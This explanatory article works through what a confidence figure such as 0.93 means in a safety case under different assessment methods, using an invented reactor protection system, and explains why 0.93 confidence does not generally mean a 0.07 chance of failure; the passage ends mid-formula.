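# Reading numerical confidence values in safety cases

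## What is a confidence figure in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear reactors, railway signalling, offshore oil platforms and automated vehicles, often because a regulator or an industrial standard requires them. A confidence figure is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly the people who assessed the argument believe its main claim. Much of the research on confidence figures uses the wider term "assurance case", which also covers arguments about other properties, such as security.

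*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the practice of spelling out the safety argument to the 1970s, when engineers had to explain how a system's design and tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s researchers began to draw these arguments as diagrams of boxes and arrows, partly in response to major accidents such as the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 workers. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) surveys the current requirements, which still differ a good deal between industries. In Canada, the regulator must accept a nuclear operator's safety case before the operator can get a licence. Carmakers need a safety case to comply with ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, but no law in Canada or the United States requires them to comply. Makers of airliner software typically don't write safety cases and rely instead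 on a very strict development process.

### The parts of a safety case

In an invented example, a chemical plant has a reactor that can overheat, and a software-based protection system must shut the reactor down when called on. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. The top claim, the main statement that the safety case is meant to support, is that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, which is a failure probability of at most 0.0001 per demand. The assessors, who judge the argument, put their confidence in that claim at 0.93.

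No single observation could settle the top claim of a safety case, so the case divides it into subclaims, and divides those further, until the lowest ones are narrow enough to assess directly with evidence such as test results, engineering calculations, and records of how equipment has behaved in service. An argument step is the reasoning that leads from a group of subclaims to the claim above them. Diemert illustrates this with the claim that it will snow tomorrow in Victoria, British Columbia. One subclaim is that a storm over the Pacific will arrive in time, supported by a model of the wind. The other is that the temperature will drop below freezing overnight, supported by past temperature records and a predictive model. The argument step is the rule that a storm plus freezing air makes snow, and a critic can dispute that rule while accepting both subclaims.

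Suppose the top claim for the reactor rests on tests with simulated demands. In a similar example, Bloomfield and Rushby need three subclaims to conclude that the testing is sound: the test procedure is sound, the software tested is the software that will actually run, and the test oracle (the means of telling whether the system responded correctly) is sound. They add a side condition that nothing else threatens the testing. Without it, all three subclaims could be true and the conclusion still false.

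A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Some defeaters undercut a claim by showing that the evidence is too weak to support it. For example, engineers may have validated the oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the protection system, and the requirements have changed a little since. The validation then doesn't cover the changed requirements. Other defeaters rebut a claim by giving evidence against it, such as a test run that the oracle marked as a success although the reactor kept running. The people building the case have to answer each defeater by showing that it does not hold or by changing the system or the argument. Failing that, they can openly accept it as a remaining doubt if they can show that its risk is negligible. This process is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people building a case for a system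 tend to read the evidence in its favour. Diemert notes that this bias may have contributed to the crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

### Who writes, assesses and acts on one

The organisation responsible for a British nuclear site, called the dutyholder, writes and owns the site's safety case. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), puts the dutyholder's needs first. Operators, maintenance staff and managers use the document, so they should help prepare it. Independent reviewers, who may include ONR inspectors, then assess it. The guide replaced two older ones in 2026. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim was to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents for running a site safely, after many had become paperwork for the regulator.

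Other industries divide the work similarly. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which defines a common notation for drawing safety arguments, includes guidance for an argument's owners, readers, authors and approvers.

An assessor produces the confidence figure for a decision maker, an executive or regulator who must decide whether the system may go into use. The two often have quite different training. Developers of advanced AI have begun to consider safety cases too, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expect the decision there to fall to executives who may have a limited technical background. A large case can run to thousands of claims and items of evidence, and few executives will work through it all, so they would understandably ask for a number. Barrett and colleagues add that a figure could help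 developers tell when they have done enough safety work, or compare one argument with another.

### Chance in the world and uncertainty about the world

In the reactor example, the figure of 1 in 10,000 concerns whether the protection system will fail on a given demand, while 0.93 concerns whether the top claim is true.

The first question is about chance in the world, which the technical literature calls aleatory uncertainty. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that some experts used to reject failure probabilities for programs altogether for this reason. But nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will cause a failure or when the plant will run into them, and a failure probability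 per demand measures that uncertainty.

The second question is about epistemic uncertainty, the limits of what the assessors know. The protection system has some failure probability, above or below 1 in 10,000, which the assessors cannot observe directly. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argued that engineers had long neglected this kind of uncertainty. Data may be incomplete, a model's assumptions may not hold, and people make mistakes in applying the model. More evidence can raise confidence in a claim, but it will rarely remove all doubt. They allow an exception for systems simple enough to test exhaustively.

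With unlimited tests that matched real operation, and a perfect oracle, the assessors could estimate the failure probability as precisely as they liked. Their uncertainty about the claim would disappear, but they still would not know whether the system would fail on the next demand.

Real test campaigns are finite, but for a simple one an assessor can compute how much uncertainty is left. Bishop and colleagues consider a system that has survived 4,602 test demands without a failure. If the tests match real operation and the oracle catches every failure, an assessor can be 99 percent confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 per demand. The same arithmetic works for the reactor protection system. If the assessors begin by treating every possible failure probability as equally likely, then after *n* demands without a failure, their doubt (one minus confidence) that the failure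 probability is at most *y* is (1 − *y*)^(*n* + 1). With *y* at 0.0001, confidence reaches 0.93 after about 26,600 failure-free demands and 0.99 after about 46,000. Confidence rises because the assessors learn more about the system, while its failure probability stays the same.

### A probability inside the claim and a confidence in the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have names for the two places where a probability can appear. An internal probability is part of the claim, as the 1 in 10,000 is, and the argument has to establish it like any other fact about the system. An external probability is a judgement about the claim, made from outside. They define confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. Write *P* for the unknown failure probability per demand, and the reactor example becomes

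Prob(*P* ≤ 0.0001) = 0.93.

The 0.93 is the confidence that *P* is at most 0.0001. The remaining 0.07 is the doubt, which is the probability that *P* exceeds 0.0001 by any amount.

Some safety cases make a top claim that contains no probability, such as the claim that the system is correct. The only probability is then the assessors' confidence in that claim.

Because a probability about a probability is confusing, Barrett and colleagues offer an analogy. A weather forecaster predicts sunshine all day tomorrow. In the past, 1 in 20 of this forecaster's sunny forecasts has been wrong, so the forecaster could add, "and I am 95 percent confident in the forecast". The 95 percent describes the reliability of the forecasting, and it is separate from the forecast even if the forecast is itself a probability. The analogy works well up to a point, but a forecaster can count many past forecasts, whereas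 the assessors of a new protection system usually have no comparable record of past safety cases that proved right or wrong. Their 0.93 is a judgement, ideally reached by consensus and with some method.

Confidence also depends on how much the claim asserts. The 26,600 failure-free demands give a confidence of 0.93 that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, but only about 0.23 that it is at most 1 in 100,000. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the computed doubt is practically zero, and any remaining doubt would come from the assumptions, such as whether the tests resembled real demands. A developer can therefore make a strong claim with lower confidence or a weaker claim with higher confidence, a choice that Barrett and colleagues describe for AI systems.

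The builders of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s, ended up making the weaker claim. Its main protection system depended on software and was originally required to meet the same target as in the reactor example, a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000 per demand. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler backup system, built without software, could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the system on that basis, and extensive testing later supported the revised figure at a high level of confidence. At the time, however, the failure probability was expressed as a number while confidence was discussed only informally, so it was unclear how confident the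 assessors were in either figure.

### How a figure arises

Most methods work upwards through the argument. Assessors first judge how far each piece of evidence establishes the claim directly above it. They may also rate the argument steps and any side conditions. A calculation, known in the literature as propagation, then combines these ratings level by level into a figure for the top claim. In one example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a subclaim at 0.8, a side condition at 0.9 and an inference at 0.95 are multiplied to give 0.684 for the claim above. The rules vary between methods and between kinds of step. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, the calculation comes last, after reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. The reactor's 0.93 would come from such a process and depend on a series of expert judgements lower in the argument.

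Many such methods exist, but few safety engineers seem to use them. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) attribute this to several causes, including two difficulties decision makers have in interpreting the result. It can be hard to tell whether a figure is acceptable. If 0.93 is enough, why not 0.92, or why not require 0.94? The figure is also easy to misread, and someone without the background may think 0.93 confidence means the system has a 0.07 probability of failing.

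## What does 0.93 measure under each method?

Suppose several teams separately assess the reactor protection system, and each reports 0.93 for the claim that it fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. The teams may still disagree about the system, because "confidence" has several definitions in this field, so 0.93 can stand for quite different quantities. This is true even if we exclude methods such as Certus, in which Diemert and Weber represent belief with fuzzy sets (sets that a value can partly belong to).

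### The probability that the claim is true

One team uses subjective probability, as Bloomfield and Rushby do. After studying the case, its members think the claim is as likely to be true as they are to draw a white ball at random from an urn with 93 white balls and 7 black ones. Another team with the same documents could reasonably arrive at 0.85. Bloomfield and Rushby add that assessors can combine these judgements with measurements, such as a record of failure-free tests.

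When confidence is a single probability, any doubt the team has about the claim counts as probability that it is false. Diemert points out that a single probability cannot express ignorance. A team might settle on 0.5 after weighing strong evidence on both sides, or because it has never seen the system.

Many methods calculate with subjective probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links the probability of each claim to those of the claims beneath it, but even these methods don't all produce the same kind of number. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that gives every claim a degree of belief from 0 (believed false) to 1 (believed true), so 0.93 has the meaning above. *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* (Graydon) describes another, by Denney and colleagues,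 that assigns a probability to each of five levels of confidence in a claim, from very low to very high. There, 0.93 could be the probability that confidence in the claim is "very high", and a reader would still need to know how probable a claim with "very high" confidence is.

### The confidence level of a test

Another team has put the system through simulated demands and reports 93 percent confidence in the sense of classical statistics. If a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, and the demands are independent of one another, it gets through *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

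1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The team sets *p* to the limit in the claim, 0.0001, and finds the smallest *n* for which the chance of at least one failure in *n* demands reaches 0.93. Dividing the logarithm of 0.07 by the logarithm of 0.9999 gives about 26,591.3, so the test needs 26,592 demands. A system exactly at the limit has a 93 percent chance of failing at least once in that test, and a worse system has a higher chance. If the protection system completes the test without a failure, the team can assert "at most 1 in 10,000" at the 93 percent level.

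The calculation gives the chance of a test result for an assumed failure probability, but a decision maker needs to infer the failure probability from the test result. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that a classical 95 percent statement typically means that software worse than the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, express the same idea in terms of the bound: of all the upper limits that testers might compute this way, the stated proportion will lie above the true failure probability. Both descriptions concern the reliability of the procedure. To find the probability that a particular claim is true, one also has to know how plausible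 it was before the test.

In an invented example, 1,000 systems take the test. Ten have a failure probability of 1 in a million, and the other 990 are slightly worse than 1 in 10,000. About 69 of the bad systems pass by luck, along with nearly all of the good ones, so only about 12 percent of the 79 or so that pass satisfy the claim. If there are instead 990 good systems and 10 bad ones, more than 99.9 percent of those that pass satisfy it, even though the confidence level is 93 percent in both cases.

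The level also holds only if the team runs the test once. Littlewood and Wright consider a regulator who, after a failure, has the fault fixed and then sets the same test again. They observe that even if no faults were fixed, a system that kept retaking the test would eventually pass. At the 93 percent level, a system right at the limit has a 7 percent chance of passing on each attempt but a better than even chance of passing at least once in ten. Someone who saw only the last test report could not tell that the system had failed earlier attempts.

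### The same test read as a probability

To turn the test result into a probability that the claim is true, a Bayesian assessor needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the assessor believed about the failure probability before the test. The earlier figure of about 26,600 demands came from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely. The exact number is 26,591, one fewer than in the classical calculation.

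Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference is always exactly one demand, because the uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary success to the record. They began working on the problem after a nuclear reactor's operator volunteered to test its software-based protection system on 5,000 demands. The target was 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure was at most 1 in 1,000. Reaching it takes 4,603 failure-free demands on the classical calculation and 4,602 on the Bayesian one. If exactly one demand fails, the totals are 6,636 and 6,635.

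The two numbers are practically identical, but that agreement depends on the prior. The uniform prior looks neutral, yet it gives the claim a probability of only 0.0001 before testing, because failure probabilities up to 1 in 10,000 make up only that fraction of the whole range. Suppose another assessor gives the developers' methods as much credit as 10,000 failure-free demands. This assessor starts with a confidence of about 0.63 and reaches 0.93 after only 16,591 test demands, while the classical calculation still requires 26,592. As Littlewood and Wright stress, the Bayesian result, unlike the classical one, is a probability statement about the failure probability itself. However, a reader has to ask what the assessor believed before testing.

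Assessors often find it hard to specify a complete prior. Salako and Zhao review a family of methods, called conservative Bayesian inference, that need only part of one. An assessor might say that they are 90 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The method then finds the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits this statement. A figure of 0.93 from such a method means "at least 0.93, if the stated beliefs are right". This caution can increase the amount of testing needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that, in examples with a small number of failures during testing, a conservative prior required roughly ten times as many demands as a more conventional one. In some settings, a single failure made the target impossible to reach, however many successes followed.

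Both the classical calculation and the simple Bayesian one assume that demands are independent. Littlewood and Wright think this is reasonable for a reactor, where real demands are probably far apart in time and the system restarts in between. Salako and Zhao are more concerned, and model systems in which one failure makes another more likely. In the most extreme case, the system either handles every demand in a test or fails every one. Passing 26,592 demands is then no more informative than passing one, and a system with a failure probability of one half would pass the whole test half the time. Few real systems can be close to this extreme, but Salako and Zhao find that ignoring a possible dependence can make the result extremely optimistic.

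### Dempster-Shafer belief

A team that uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory, can leave part of its belief uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the idea with a noisy sensor pointed at a signal light. An observer divides "belief mass" among red, yellow and green, but can also assign mass to weaker judgements such as "red or yellow" or "any of the three". A claim in a safety case is either true or false, so the team can divide the mass among "true", "false" and "true or false", the last of which leaves it uncommitted. The three masses add up to 1.

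Belief in the claim is the mass on "true". Plausibility is 1 minus the belief that the claim is false, so it includes the uncommitted mass. In the theory, belief and plausibility are lower and upper bounds on the probability of the claim.

Two teams could both report a belief of 0.93 in the reactor claim for different reasons:

- One team has good test results but hasn't yet checked the test oracle for a rare kind of demand. It puts 0.93 on "true", leaves 0.07 uncommitted and puts nothing on "false". Plausibility is 1, so the probability of the claim could be anywhere from 0.93 to 1.
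- The other has finished its checks and found a few results that point towards a higher failure probability. It puts 0.93 on "true" and 0.07 on "false". Plausibility is 0.93, the same as belief, so the probability is exactly 0.93.

A decision maker might ask the team with the unchecked oracle to finish its work, and ask the team with the adverse results to explain them. The belief figure alone doesn't show which request to make. Low values are even easier to misread, because a belief of 0 can mean either that the team is sure the claim is false or that it has no evidence. Only the plausibility distinguishes these cases.

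Some methods built on the theory use "confidence" for yet another quantity. The method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, which Diemert and Weber take as representative, uses two ratings. The "decision" has five levels, from fully rejectable to fully acceptable, and the "confidence" has five levels of conviction behind that decision. Assessors can therefore be highly confident in rejecting a claim, and a summary that included only the confidence rating could present a firm rejection as strong support.

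Subjective logic, a related theory, also separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty. These three numbers add up to 1. A fourth, the base rate, is the claim's probability in the absence of any evidence, usually 0.5 for a claim that is either true or false. The four numbers form an "opinion", which corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over the possible values of a probability. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) write in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that the mean of the curve encodes belief and its variance captures uncertainty. Strictly, the mean is belief plus the base rate times uncertainty. With belief at 0.93, uncertainty at 0.07 and a base rate of 0.5, the mean is 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.965. If the 0.07 is disbelief instead, the mean is 0.93 and the curve narrows to a spike, as if the evidence were unlimited.

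In the usual conversion between opinions and observations, a belief of 0.93 with 0.07 uncertainty corresponds to about 27 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones. After 27 successful test demands, a team could report a belief of 0.93 that the system will handle a demand correctly. A tester needs nearly a thousand times as many successful demands to reach 93 percent confidence that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000.

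Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that either theory belongs in the main body of a safety argument, though they find both plausible for weighing evidence. They argue that methods based on these theories are meant to assess the logic, the objections and the strength of the argument all at once, whereas their own method leaves the calculation until last. This criticism applies most strongly to a finished case. While defeaters are still open, a team has good reason to record whether it lacks evidence or has evidence against the claim.

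### A count of resolved defeaters

The last team has listed 15 defeaters and resolved 14 of them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed this kind of count as a measure of confidence in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). They took the idea from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who had developed Francis Bacon's principle that a hypothesis gains support as investigators eliminate reasons to doubt it. Cohen called the result a Baconian probability. For this team it is 14/15, which looks like a fraction and comes to 0.933 if divided.

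Goodenough and colleagues warn against dividing the two counts. In their example, 2/4 must not become 1/2, because 2/4 means that two of four known reasons for doubt, or defeaters, are still open, whereas 1/2 means that one of two is. Similarly, 14 of 15 leaves one defeater open and 28 of 30 leaves two, although both divide to 0.933. Goodenough and colleagues write that confidence in their sense has "little or nothing to do with" the ordinary probability that a claim is true.

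Goodenough and colleagues show the difference with a small program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, one that causes a failure whenever that block runs. A single successful test runs three of the four blocks, so the count goes from 0/4 to 3/4. If about one block in a thousand contains such an error, the test raises the probability that the program has none only from 0.996 to 0.999. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count because it shows more clearly why the test should increase confidence. That is a fair point in its favour, but a ratio of 0.75 can then accompany a probability of 0.999.

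The ratio also depends on how a team arranges the argument. The same program has two possible paths from start to finish, and the test covers one of them. An argument by paths therefore gives 1/2, while the argument by blocks gave 3/4, though both leave one source of doubt open. For this reason, Goodenough and colleagues say that readers can't use the counts to compare arguments. In the reactor case, a team could split one of its 14 resolved defeaters into ten smaller ones and report 23 of 24, or 0.958, without learning anything new. If the team instead discovered another problem that it couldn't yet resolve, the count would become 14 of 16 and the ratio would fall to 0.875, even though the system was no worse and the team knew more about it.

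A simple count also ignores that some defeaters matter more than others. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it for later work. When 14 of 15 defeaters are resolved, the remaining one might concern a missing signature or a test oracle that doesn't work. The breakdown is more informative than the total in a fuller version of their program example, where the assessors have resolved 4 of 8 defeaters but none of the three that concern the trustworthiness of the test evidence. The count also omits defeaters that the assessors haven't identified. Graydon notes that if these are important, the count can be high while the true probability of the claim is low, though he adds that an expert's estimate of the probability might then be too high as well.

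Extra evidence can also leave the count unchanged. If resolving a defeater requires 15,000 successful tests, running 30,000 resolves it no further, but a Bayesian's confidence would keep rising. Diemert reports Graydon's more general objection that the counts only put results in order. On a fixed list, resolving another defeater is an improvement, but the count doesn't show how large. It is safest to report such a result as "14 of 15" and describe the remaining defeater.

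### The meanings side by side

All the rows below concern the claim that the protection system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000.

| Method | What 0.93 means | What the missing 0.07 means | Likeliest confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective probability | The assessors' probability that the claim is true | Their probability that the claim is false | Taking 0.07 for the system's failure probability |
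| Classical confidence level | The chance that a system exactly at the limit would fail the test | The chance that such a system would pass | Taking 0.93 for the probability that the claim is true |
| Bayesian analysis of tests | The probability that the claim is true, given the prior and the results | The probability that the system is worse than the limit | Forgetting that another prior would give another figure |
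| Dempster-Shafer belief, 0.07 uncommitted | The belief committed to the claim | Belief not committed either way | Taking a lack of evidence for evidence against the claim |
| Dempster-Shafer belief, 0.07 disbelief | The belief committed to the claim | Belief that the claim is false | Taking evidence against the claim for a lack of evidence |
| Subjective logic | The belief part of an opinion | Disbelief, uncertainty or a mixture of them | Taking belief for the mean of the beta distribution |
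| Baconian count, 14 of 15 | Nothing by itself; the result is 14 resolved defeaters out of 15 | One open defeater of unstated weight | Dividing the count and reading it as a probability |

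## Does 0.93 confidence mean a 0.07 chance of failure?

Diemert and Weber imagine a non-expert who sees the number out of context and objects that "0.93 confidence means there is 0.07 probability of system failure". They present this as a misreading but don't work out the chance of failure. The objection is wrong for the reactor protection system, usually by a large factor, but exactly right for some other claims, so readers need a way to tell these cases apart.

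A failure probability applies to one demand, an hour of operation or a stated period such as the life of the plant. A protection system with a 0.07 chance of failing on each demand would be unacceptable, while the same chance over forty years might be tolerable. A confidence value has no such unit, because it concerns whether a claim is true. The 0.07 left after subtracting 0.93 from 1 has no unit either, which is a sign that it isn't a failure probability.

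Suppose 0.93 is the assessors' probability that the claim is true, not a statistical confidence level or a belief value with some belief left uncommitted. The remaining 0.07 is then the probability that the claim is false. The chance of failure also depends on how likely the system is to fail if the claim is true and how likely it is to fail if the claim is false.

### From doubt to a chance of failure

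The protection system could fail on a demand whether or not the claim about it is true. Let *a* be the probability of failure on a demand if the claim is true, and *b* the probability if it is false. Weighting each by the probability of its case gives the total:

P(failure) = 0.93*a* + 0.07*b*.

If the assessors have a range of values in mind for either case, *a* or *b* is the average over that range.

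The claim says that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, so *a* is at most 0.0001. A cautious reader can set it at that limit. The confidence figure, however, contains almost no information about *b*, except that it is above 0.0001. Suppose the assessors think that a protection system which misses its target would typically fail on about 1 demand in 100. With *b* at 0.01, the chance of failure on a demand is

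0.93 × 0.0001 + 0.07 × 0.01 = 0.000793,

or about 1 in 1,260. The misreading overstates it by a factor of 88.

The formula gives 0.07 only if *b* is about 0.999. So anyone who takes 0.07 as the chance of failure assumes that a system that misses its target will fail on nearly every demand. But the claim is also false if the system fails on 1.1 demands in 10,000, and in use nobody could tell such a system from one that just meets the target.

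Sometimes the evidence determines *b*. If the 0.93 came entirely from a uniform prior and 26,591 failure-free test demands, the chance of failure on the next demand would be 1 in 26,593, or about 0.000038, which is less than half the claimed limit. With so many successes, the system is very unlikely to be much worse than the limit, and *b* is only about 0.00014. But doubts about the tests or the test oracle could make *b* far higher, and in most safety cases such doubts account for a good part of the 0.07.

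Using the claimed limit of 0.0001 as the chance of failure would also be a mistake, because it ignores the doubt. With *b* at 0.01, the chance of failure is about eight times the limit, and 88 percent of it comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that this is typical of new safety-critical systems, and that the usual way of stating risk leaves out this possibility. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong pre-operation assessments can be. A stronger claim doesn't help much if confidence in it stays the same. If the reactor's assessors were 0.93 confident in a limit of 1 in a million, and *b* were still 0.01, the chance of failure would only fall from 0.000793 to about 0.0007.

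### The worst case for a single demand

Assessors who can say nothing about *b* have to allow for the worst case, where the system fails on every demand and *b* is 1. The formula then gives 0.070093.

Bloomfield and colleagues derived this bound in general form. They imagined an expert who will say only that the failure probability is below some limit *y*, with doubt *x*. Many different sets of beliefs fit that statement. The most pessimistic one puts all of the expert's confidence exactly at *y* and all of the doubt at certain failure. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then

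(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For the reactor this is again 0.07 + 0.0001 − 0.000007 = 0.070093. So 0.07 is very close to the highest chance of failure on one demand that is consistent with the assessors' statement. It would be a reasonable estimate only if the system either meets its target or never works at all.

A cautious assessor may still want the bound, because engineers often need a single failure probability for the protection system to work out the risk from a whole plant. A claim with a confidence attached doesn't give them one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe this difficulty at Sizewell B, where nobody had said how to treat the remaining 1 percent if "sufficiently confident" meant 99 percent confident. Engineers can use the bound, 0.070093, in the plant calculation as if it were the known failure probability, because it already includes the doubt. The assessors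 don't have to specify a complete prior, and any error overstates the risk.

The bound is always larger than the doubt, however strong the claim. To treat a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 as established, an expert could claim 1 in 10,000, but would need 99.91 percent confidence in that claim. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999 percent confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues, who call this kind of reasoning "unforgiving", doubt that real experts would ever express that much confidence or that anyone would believe them.

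Applied to the reactor, the method of Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues lowers the bound on the chance of failure from about 0.07 to about 0.00037 after only 100 failure-free demands, because a system that fails every time could not have produced that record. The 0.93 must be the assessors' confidence before those demands, or they would count those demands twice.

The assessors also have to recalculate the worst case. If they kept *b* at 1, a single success would make them certain that the claim is true, which is absurd. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that an assumption can be pessimistic before operation and optimistic afterwards for this reason. After 100 successes, the most damaging value of *b* is about 0.01, because a system that fails that often is bad enough to matter but has a fair chance of getting through 100 demands.

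Even a perfect record can't bring this bound below the original limit, because in the worst case, all of the 0.93 lies exactly at 1 in 10,000. Most experts would find that too pessimistic after years without a failure. The limitation disappears if they give some probability to the system having no faults. In one example from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, an expert starts with 90 percent confidence in a limit of 0.0005. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the bound is 0.000539. If the expert is instead 90 percent confident that there are no faults, the bound is 0.000039.

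### Backup claims

Assessors can also lower the worst case before operation begins, by making a weaker claim about the same system and holding it with more confidence. Suppose the reactor's assessors are 0.93 confident that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and 0.999 confident that it fails on at most 1 in 100. There are now three possibilities:

- With probability 0.93, the main claim is true, and the failure probability is at most 0.0001.
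- With probability 0.069, the main claim is false but the backup claim is true, and the failure probability is at most 0.01.
- With probability 0.001, both claims are false, and the system might fail every time.

The worst case is 0.000093 + 0.00069 + 0.001 = 0.001783, about a fortieth of the bound without the backup claim. More than half of this total comes from the 0.001 term. If the assessors were certain of the backup claim, the result would be the 0.000793 calculated earlier.

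Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give a formula for the case where assessors add a backup claim that they treat as certain. If assessors are 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most one in a billion, and certain that it is at most 1 in 1,000, the chance of an accident on the next demand is at most about 1 in 100,000. Without the backup claim, that limit would be 1 in 100, but even with it, the limit is ten thousand times the original one in a billion. They recommend building arguments from a sequence of such claims, each with a probability of being true if the previous one is false.

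That conditional probability is hard to justify. In the reactor example, confidence of 0.999 in the backup claim implies that, even if the main claim is false, the assessors are about 98.6 percent sure that the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100. They can't base this on evidence that would have misled them about the main claim. If the main claim is false because the test oracle missed failures, the test results are also weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. A good backup claim therefore needs some evidence of its own, such as the same equipment's record at other plants.

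Bloomfield and colleagues considered a similar assumption, that the assessors could not be wrong by more than a factor of 100, and thought it harder to defend than the worst case. For the reactor, a factor of 100 gives the *b* of 0.01 used above, so that value also needs justification. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly.

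### Over a thousand demands

A protection system has to work for more than one demand. Suppose it will face 1,000, with *a* at 0.0001 and *b* at 0.01, and that for a system with a given failure probability each demand is independent of the others. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.095. If the claim is false, it is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or about 0.99996. The total is

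0.93 × 0.095 + 0.07 × 0.99996 ≈ 0.16.

Treating the 1,000 demands as independent, each with the average failure chance of 0.000793, overstates the chance of at least one failure by a factor of more than three. It gives 1 − (1 − 0.000793)^1,000, or about 0.55.

The plant has one protection system, which is either good or bad for all 1,000 demands. The shortcut would be correct if the plant instead installed a different system before each demand, drawn at random from a stock in which 7 percent were bad. Both calculations give an average of 0.793 failures, as long as nobody intervenes after a failure. But with a single system, most of those failures occur in the 7 percent of cases where the system is bad, with about ten failures in each. Most of the other cases have no failures.

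| Failure probability if the claim is false (*b*) | Chance of failure on one demand | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands | Result of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.000107 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.000163 | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.000793 | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 0.070093 | 15.9% | Over 99.9% |

The shortcut does little harm when a false claim would be only slightly false. It does the most harm when applied to the cautious bound, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues warn against using the bound this way to predict a long run of demands. Once *b* is high enough to make a failure almost certain within 1,000 demands, raising it further makes almost no difference, because the false case can't contribute more than 0.07 to the chance of failure.

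In every row, though, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands is above 0.07. Even a system exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 will sometimes fail, and over 1,000 demands such failures contribute almost 9 percentage points of the 16 percent total. Over 10,000 demands, the total reaches about 66 percent. So 0.07 is roughly the maximum chance of failure on one demand, but the chance of at least one failure over a system's lifetime can be much higher.

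The same doubt can also apply to several plants. If ten reactors use the same software and the doubt concerns a flaw in it, a regulator who approves all ten is not taking ten independent risks. All ten systems are probably good, but there is a 7 percent chance that all ten are bad.

The same doubt about the claim applies to every demand, so the first few demands also provide evidence about whether the claim is true. With *b* at 0.01, a failure on the first demand would raise the probability that the claim is false from 7 percent to 88 percent, while 100 successes without a failure would lower it to below 3 percent. A decision maker who allows the system into use can therefore plan what to do after an early failure.

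### Claims for which the reading is right

Suppose the top claim were "the protection system will not fail on any demand in the next ten years". This claim is false exactly when the system fails at least once in those ten years. If the assessors are 0.93 confident in it, the chance of at least one failure in that period is exactly 0.07. In the formula, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, with "failure" meaning at least one failure in the period. The non-expert's remark is correct for a claim like this, provided the remark states the period.

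A reader can check by asking whether the claim being false would mean that the failure had happened. For "at most 1 in 10,000" it would not, because the system's chance of failure could be higher than that and the system could still handle every demand it ever meets.

Claims that software contains no faults lie somewhere in between. Here a fault means one that could cause a dangerous failure, so *a* is 0, but a faulty program may run for a long time before it meets the circumstances that make it fail. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability of surviving *n* independent demands as

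*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*,

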